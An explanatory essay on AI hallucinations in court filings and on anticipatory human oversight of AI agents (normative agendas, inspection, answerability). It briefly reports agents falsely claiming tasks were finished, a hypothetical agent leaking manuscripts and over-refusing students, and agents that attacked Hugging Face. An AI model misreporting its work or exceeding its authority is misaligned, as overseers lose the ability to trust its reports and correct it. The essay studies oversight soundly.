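Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these cases. It listed 2,184 on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the vendor blog Vaquill (2026). Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, typically false citations. He generally leaves out mere allegations but includes some at his discretion. He invites readers to send him cases, and The Straits Times cautions that a crowd-sourced list can't be definitive.

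The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had naively assumed the publicity about Mata would warn other lawyers off.

The rising total in Charlotin's database doesn't show that sanctions are failing. A running total can only go up, and far more people now use AI to write legal documents than in 2023. Suppose AI-drafted filings rise from 10,000 to 40,000 a year, while the share with a false citation that somebody catches falls from 1% to 0.5%. The number of cases doubles, from 100 to 200, even though lawyers have become twice as careful. Judging whether sanctions work would require knowing how many people file AI-drafted documents, which the database doesn't record.

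Reporting has also grown. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, and more people know where to send a case once they find one. eDiscovery Today objects that if better detection explained the increase, people should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. Detection probably isn't the whole explanation, but growing use of AI could explain much of the rest. People are also unlikely to recheck the citations in thousands of closed cases.

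Many of the people in the database have no law licence, so the threat of suspension can't deter them, though a judge can still fine them or dismiss their case. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis in which 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves.

The number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Keckley (2026) in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*. The decline doesn't prove that sanctions work. Lawyers may have become more careful, but models may also have improved, or courts may have stopped writing about routine examples.

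### Does a fine pay for the check?

Suppose checking the citations in a filing costs a lawyer $200 of her time and would catch every false one. If she doesn't check, there is a 5% chance that the filing contains a false citation. A false citation has a 60% chance of being discovered, and she would then be fined $5,000. Her expected fine is 0.05 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $150. Not checking saves her $50 on average, so she won't check if she cares only about money.

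But being caught may cost her much more than the fine, because clients may leave or a regulator may suspend her. If being caught loses her $20,000 of business and brings a 10% chance of a suspension that costs her $100,000, it adds an expected $30,000 to the fine, which changes the result.

| What discovery costs the lawyer | Average cost if discovered | Expected cost of not checking |
|---|---|---|
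| Fine only | $5,000 | $150 |
| Fine and possible suspension | $15,000 | $450 |
| Fine and lost business | $25,000 | $750 |
| All three | $35,000 | $1,050 |

The check saves her money if the discovery of a false citation would cost her more than about $6,670 on average, so even a modest loss of business would be enough. The result also depends on how often the tool makes mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools. If 17% of unchecked filings contained a false citation, the expected fine alone would be $510. But those rates may not apply to current tools or to a whole filing.

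The federal appeals court for the western United States suspended a lawyer for six months over an AI-drafted brief and false statements about how he had used AI. Mullane (2026) explains in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* that the immigration courts then suspended him for six months too. In November 2026 Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments. Both lawyers had lied to judges, so a lawyer who admits her mistake at once probably runs a much smaller risk of suspension.

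A bigger problem for deterrence is that lawyers may not make this calculation, or may base it on wrong estimates. Schwartz testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. If he believed that, his expected fine was zero, and a larger fine would have made no difference. Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico defence lawyer, gave a similar explanation in 2026 after ChatGPT invented witnesses and police testimony in his appeal brief, and one of the judges asked whether he watched the news, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*.

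The lawyer's calculation also leaves out other people's losses. If a false citation causes more than $4,000 of harm on average, the $200 check is worthwhile overall, even if nobody discovers the mistake. In Flycatcher, the opponent's fees and costs alone came to almost ten times that $4,000, though over several filings. A fine also doesn't repair the harm. Aarons's client was appealing against a life sentence for murder, and fining Aarons did not give the client a sound brief.

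Still, accountability can lead people to start reading what they receive. After the Ayinde case, the head of the law centre told his staff to check every citation they received from a barrister. The court didn't have to supervise the centre's work for this to happen.

### When nobody on the other side reads

In all these cases, an opponent, a judge or a judge's assistant read the filing and caught the problem. Litigation provides unusually good readers. An opponent is trained to check citations and has a strong reason to want them to be false. The judge has to consider the argument before deciding the case.

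It is unusually easy to prove that a case was invented. A New York lawyer told a court that she manually checked her citations, but the judge called this "obviously false", because a check would have exposed the inventions at once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports that she had to pay $2,500. When a developer approves a permission prompt without reading it, there is no such evidence. Even in court, a misdescribed real case is harder to catch, since the reader has to read and understand the decision.

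Other documents get much less scrutiny. If a lawyer sends a client a letter of advice based on an invented case, the client may follow it. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to look up a decision. The lawyer is just as accountable, but nobody will ask her to answer for a mistake that nobody discovers. If the chance of discovery is zero, the expected penalty is also zero, even if she would lose her licence if caught.

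The housing office's letters are more like the letter of advice than a court filing. The landlord is accountable for them, but tenants have no legal team to check them. Heavier penalties for the landlord would achieve little unless somebody also read some of the letters.

That reader wouldn't need to read everything. In the example, discovery costs the lawyer $25,000 in fines and lost business, and checking pays for itself if the chance of discovery is above 16%. A law firm could exceed that chance by having someone independent check one filing in six, chosen at random, if that person caught every false citation and the penalties were as severe. At $200 a check, this would cost about $33 per filing. It would work only if the lawyers knew about the checks and believed that their tools could make mistakes.

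## Instructions given in advance as a form of oversight

A law firm that checks one filing in six is still checking finished work. A person can also tell a system beforehand what it may do, let it run, and later read enough of its record to improve the instructions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that this can be genuine oversight even though nobody reads each output before it takes effect.

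Baum and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, processing dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve every action, she would gain little from having an agent. If she only reviewed overall patterns afterwards, the agent would have worked all that time without being told what matters to her. Baum and colleagues want her to tell it in advance, in addition to monitoring and later review.

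### From agenda to revision

Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machines, divided the supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest part to do well for long, and it becomes less feasible as the machine does more on its own. Baum and colleagues therefore have the supervisor do most of the work before and after the run, much as a manager sets goals for an employee and assesses the results. But an employee picks up unwritten norms from colleagues, and a manager can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. Since neither works reliably with an agent, the research leader has to write down her norms.

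She does this in what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. It states the purposes of the work and which comes first when they conflict. It limits the agent's authority, so that the agent may, for example, decline meetings but not send out unpublished manuscripts. It lists considerations, such as her commitment to her students, for cases that no rule settles. It also gives conditions for escalation, such as high uncertainty or a new situation, under which the agent must hand the matter back to her.

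Something then has to make the agent follow the agenda. Training can shape how it responds to reasons, and its own software can withhold certain tools. Outside controls can block an action or call a person, much as an automatic limit could have stopped Knight Capital's router. If none of these works, the agenda records what she wanted but doesn't control what the agent does.

Each of the agent's decisions during the run may look reasonable. It might turn down a student's request for a meeting because a journalist has already booked the slot. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns down are students. It may also have a good reason each time it forwards a confidential manuscript, yet end up sending it to far more people than she would accept.

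The research leader can see such patterns when she reviews the whole week. She may discover that she held a commitment to students she had never written down, or find cases where the agenda didn't specify which of two considerations should take priority. People the agent dealt with may also object to something she had thought acceptable. She then revises the agenda for the next run. Baum and colleagues expect her to do this at several intervals, from a quick look at the end of a working session to a broader review when her job changes.

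Inspection takes much less time than reading everything. At 30 messages an hour, the agent handles 1,200 in a 40-hour week, and reading them at a minute each would take 20 hours. A count of refusals by type of correspondent takes a few minutes and would reveal the problem with students. But a count shows only the patterns that somebody thought to count. If the agent wrote curtly to applicants from abroad, she would notice only by reading some of the replies.

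The process also makes three demands on the system.

| Demand | What the system must allow | An arrangement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Articulability | The principal (the person for whom the agent acts) can express her reasons, including their exceptions | A closed list of rules says to decline unsolicited media requests, and has no room for the old collaborator who now writes as a journalist |
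| Inspectability | A person can compare what the agent did over time with the agenda | The system stores a million justifications that nobody could read |
| Modifiability | Her revisions reach the agent reliably and soon enough | Each change requires retraining, so the next inspection covers work done under the old agenda |

### Tracking and tracing

Baum and colleagues build on a theory from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people called for "meaningful human control" without settling what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it. They held that being in the loop is not enough, because a person can influence one part of a process but lack the information or options to influence the parts that matter morally. The clerk in the housing office is in this position.

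Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The system should behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its pictures, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, if an agent refuses few students in a quiet week, that doesn't show that it tracks the research leader's commitment to them. A better test would be to change that part of the agenda and see whether the agent's decisions change.

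Tracking alone doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon which faithfully carries out a commander's unlawful plan can be under meaningful human control, and they say the commander would then clearly be culpable.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because each group has only one of the two kinds of understanding.

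Responsibility can be traced to an earlier act. A drunk driver who cannot control her car when it crashes is still responsible because she chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a pilot whose collision-avoidance system takes over in an emergency. Before flying, he should check, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do his duty. Starting a system can therefore matter morally as the last good opportunity to check it. Its designers have a duty to make that check reasonably easy.

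The theory also distinguishes reasons by how near they are to an action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, developed this distinction for self-driving cars. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells their example of Lucy, who takes the wheel on her way home. The car lets her drive until it detects that she isn't slowing down for an obstruction, then takes back control. Her wish to drive is a near reason, and it conflicts with the more distant reason of safety. In the research leader's case, a full diary is a near reason for refusing a student, and her commitment to teaching is a distant reason. Her agenda gives the agent the distant reasons because it might otherwise ignore them, even if it handled every near reason perfectly.

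Kozlovski objects that even if a system identifies all the right reasons, they may not settle what to do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which neither a career in law nor one as a clarinettist is better, yet the two aren't exactly equal. The research leader could face a similar choice if she owed her funder a report on the day a student needed urgent help. A reasonable answer is for the agenda to require the agent to refer such choices to her, but then she has to be available, and the more often her reasons conflict, the less she can delegate.

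Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, raises a different problem. Some moral reasons may apply to everybody, so the fact that a system responds to them doesn't show who controls it. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda come from the principal's roles. She must protect a manuscript because she belongs to her institution, and make time for students because she supervises them. They accept that this restricts their account to cases where somebody has such a role. In the housing office, the person with that role is probably the head of housing, who can change how the scheme works, rather than the clerk.

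### What remains without inspection

Suppose the research leader writes a careful agenda and never looks at the results. The agenda's limits still work, so if the software blocks the agent from sending manuscripts, none go out. She also still sees whatever the agent refers to her. But she has lost her main way of discovering harm she didn't foresee when she wrote the agenda. The students keep losing their meetings, and nobody has a reason to revise the agenda.

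Baum and colleagues treat skipped or careless inspection as a failure by the principal. They don't count writing an agenda and keeping logs as oversight if nobody uses the logs. Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as a way of being on the loop, but only if the person can inspect the system's behaviour and revise the limits. They class a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design, not corrective involvement.

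By this definition, being unable to revisit a choice is different from not bothering to. An engineer who makes a setting permanent has designed the system. The research leader who ignores her logs is still on the loop but is neglecting her role. The same is true of the head of housing, who could start overseeing the scheme tomorrow, although his tenants are no better off until he does.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much limits and inspection might each contribute. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses ten student requests a week, and the group works 40 weeks a year. An instruction to refer doctoral students' requests to the research leader would prevent half of these refusals. If she inspects the record every Friday, with a 50% chance each time of noticing the problem, she notices it after two weeks on average and corrects the agenda before the following Monday.

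| Arrangement | Wrong refusals a week before correction | Average total in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bare start | 10 | 400 |
| Start with limits | 5 | 200 |
| Start with inspection but no limits | 10 | 20 |
| Start with limits and inspection | 5 | 10 |

Inspection helps more than limits here because the error repeats and each instance does modest harm. Limits matter more when a single mistake can't be undone, since inspecting the output afterward can't get a manuscript back from a competitor. The two can also interfere with each other. If halving the errors halved her chance of noticing them in any week, she would take four weeks on average to notice them, and the last total would rise to 20.

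### Answering without being at fault

When an agent does harm, Baum and colleagues ask what its principal's role required of her. A driver has to guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injuring patients. On their view, somebody who puts an agent to work meets the equivalent duty by writing, inspecting and revising its agenda. They judge her by whether her agenda suited her role and whether she inspected the agent's work as closely as the risks required, not by whether she foresaw the particular message that caused harm.

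If a student complains about the refusals, the research leader owes the student an answer. The leader might justify what happened, or admit that the agenda was wrong but explain why blaming her would be unfair. She might also show that the harm fell outside her duties or that the agent didn't cause it. If she can do none of these, she can acknowledge the harm or apologize. She becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

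Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, following their co-author Maximilian Kiener. Kiener (2024) illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. On Kiener's view, the driver still has to answer for the death. "Strict" comes from the law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence.

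The philosopher David Shoemaker would disagree. As Baum and colleagues present his view, a person is answerable only if she had the ability and the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did. If a leak was unforeseeable, the research leader had no such opportunity when it happened, and if her agenda was flawless, she has nothing to reconsider. Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier, when a person can still take precautions against that type of harm. The reasons against leaking a manuscript are also reasons to take precautions against leaks, so the leader had a chance to respond to them each time she worked on the agenda.

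This reply is convincing for familiar types of harm such as leaks. It is weaker for a type nobody had imagined, because she could hardly have taken precautions against it. Kiener could describe the type more broadly, as harm to her correspondents, but then almost anyone has had an opportunity, so the requirement excludes very little.

Kozlovski takes a narrower view of answerability, using the example of Herbert, an executive who rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited system. Herbert has good reason to trust the system and can't see that it is biased against Black women. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert isn't answerable for the discrimination because he can't give the reasons behind the recommendation. Baum and colleagues think a person still has a right to an answer when nobody can reconstruct those reasons. The applicant could presumably still ask Herbert why he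 relied on the system and what checks he made, which may be more useful to her than hearing that he only passed on its verdict.

Baum and colleagues then distinguish four situations in which an agent might do harm.

| Situation | Possible example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda and inspection were reasonable, but harm occurred anyway | A draft leaks through an exchange unlike any before it | The research leader, without blame |
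| The principal was careless in writing, inspecting or revising | She never looks at whom the agent refuses | The research leader, who may also deserve blame |
| The system failed to take up or obey a reasonable agenda | The agent sends a manuscript despite a clear limit | The provider |
| Several agents or principals were involved | Two people's agents negotiate with each other | Baum and colleagues leave this for later work |

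A provider's failure doesn't necessarily release the principal from responsibility. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity, with one person's share reducing another's. The research leader and the provider may each owe the student a full answer, and somebody then has to decide whom she should ask first. Baum and colleagues don't settle the separate question of who should pay compensation.

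The account is also limited to principals who are individual people. It doesn't yet cover a landlord that is an organization, or agents that act together, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the phrase "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine that learns causes harm that nobody controlled or foresaw well enough to be fairly held responsible for. M. C. Elish's 2019 term "moral crumple zone" describes the opposite danger, in which blame falls on a person who had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

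Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a case that fits Elish's term, though they don't use the term for it. A car manufacturer knows the limits of its self-driving system and knows that people are poor at taking over suddenly, but still uses its terms and conditions to shift all responsibility for accidents to drivers. The drivers know they are responsible but badly overestimate what the car can do.

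Strict answerability avoids the gap, at least for harms within a principal's role, because somebody always owes an answer. But it might seem to create a crumple zone, since it makes a person answer for actions she chose not to control. Baum and colleagues guard against this by distinguishing owing an answer from deserving blame, and by allowing that the provider may have to answer too.

These protections are adequate in theory, but in practice they depend on other people respecting the distinction. If a newspaper names a research leader in a story about a leak, she may suffer for it before anybody hears her explanation.

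The account is more helpful for the clerk in the housing office. She didn't write the instructions and can't revise them, so whoever can revise them has the duty to answer for them. If the office named her as the responsible human because she presses the button, it would be making her a crumple zone. Kozlovski similarly argues that, in the case of the Uber self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, naming the test driver as responsible would not have been enough to satisfy the tracing condition. That condition also requires that the person have suitable training and a system that lets her act on her responsibility.

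### The illusion of control

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could produce an illusion of control. The agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions it generates can look like control even when nobody exercises any. Knight Capital's chief executive certified the firm's controls a few months before its router ran out of control, and an office could treat inspecting an agent as a similar formality.

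They reply that their account makes the illusion easier to recognize. A genuine agenda contains reasons and exceptions, unlike a list written to satisfy a regulator. Genuine inspection goes beyond producing records and compares what the agent did over time with that agenda. The principal remains answerable, however much paperwork she has completed. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion.

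The reply only partly succeeds, because somebody has to examine the documents to tell a good agenda from an empty one. If nobody reads the agent's output, perhaps nobody reads the inspection reports either. Answerability, like a lawyer's accountability for a filing, works only if somebody discovers the harm. The office could test the inspections by planting faults in the record, as Anthropic did with permission prompts. Without such a test, a year of reports with no problems could mean either that the agent worked well or that nobody looked.

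Inspection also takes time, and Baum and colleagues expect a principal without support to fail even if the system is well designed. They want institutions to treat her time as essential. But the pressures that lead people to stop reading outputs also apply to inspection, which costs money every week and usually finds nothing dramatic. She also may not be free to write the agenda she wants, because her employer or funder can impose terms. The people affected need some way to object too, but a student who receives a polite refusal may not know that an agent sent it.

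Another objection concerns luck, since two research leaders could write identical agendas and inspect them equally carefully, and only one might have a leak. Baum and colleagues admit that their account changes where luck enters but doesn't remove it. A principal now depends less on how the agent happens to act in one case and more on whether her agenda happened to anticipate the cases that arose. They argue that she needn't be blamed for bad luck, because she can excuse a gap she couldn't reasonably have foreseen. This protects her from unfair blame, but luck still determines which of the two leaders has to explain herself.

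Baum and colleagues doubt that current systems meet their three demands. They cite a study of agents in live use that found eleven kinds of failure, including false reports that a task was finished. An inspector who relied on such reports would approve unfinished work. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need this form of oversight and can't yet have it, people should postpone using them.
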